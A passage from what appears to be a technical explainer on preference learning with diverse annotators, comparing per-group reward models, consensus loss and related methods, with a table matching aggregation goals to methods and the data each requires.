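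If the log records each annotator's group, a developer can fit one reward model per group and average their scores. Shirali and colleagues suggest using the average to relabel the comparisons and then running DPO on the new labels, which avoids reinforcement learning. The developer can weight the groups by their share of users instead of labels, which corrects for uneven recruitment. The same approach works for labelling criteria, with one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

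Training a separate reward model for each group and averaging their scores uses all the data, but it requires enough labels from each group, a training run for each and storage for all the models. It also relies on noise in the labels to measure strength of preference. In the running example, people never make mistakes, so each group's scores would grow without limit and the average would depend on when training stopped.

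**Keeping only unanimous labels.** The consensus loss described earlier also aims at average welfare, but it needs a label from every group on every pair and discards the pairs on which groups disagree. These disagreements are hard to use even with only two groups. If the groups' gaps in value between y and z are Δ₁ and Δ₂ and they disagree, the odds that the first group picked y are e^(Δ₁−Δ₂). This depends on the difference between the gaps and gives no direct information about their average.

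The waste grows quickly with the number of groups. If ten groups are each evenly split, all ten agree on about one comparison in 512. In the running example, the groups never agree on any pair, so there would be no training data. Averaging separate reward models is usually a better use of such expensive labels.

### Matching the method to the goal

The methods in the first six rows of the table need only pooled comparisons, so a developer can try them on existing data. Methods that depend on win rates still need many labels per pair, or a model that reliably predicts those rates.

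| Goal | Method | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Find responses that divide people | Distributional preference learning | Pooled comparisons; several labels on some pairs to check it |
| Reduce the effect of near-duplicates | Weighted Bradley–Terry loss | Pooled comparisons and a measure of similarity |
| Follow majorities | Majority-vote labels, or the order that agrees with the most labels | Pooled comparisons with enough labels on every pair |
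| Handle majority cycles and limit the worst-case loss of average welfare | Nash learning | Pooled comparisons and a model that predicts win rates |
| Give each response a share of output close to its support | Proportional output | Pooled win rates, with near-duplicates grouped |
| Avoid responses that some people or criteria rate very low | Distributional preference learning, scored by a low quantile | Pooled comparisons |
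| Keep the split of opinion on each pair | Calibrated ensemble of reward models | Several labels per pair, without identities |
| Move DPO closer to average welfare | Variance correction | Two comparisons linked to each annotator |
| Estimate average welfare across known groups | Separate reward models, averaged | Group membership and many labels from each group |
| Learn average welfare with a single loss | Consensus loss | A label from every group on every pair |
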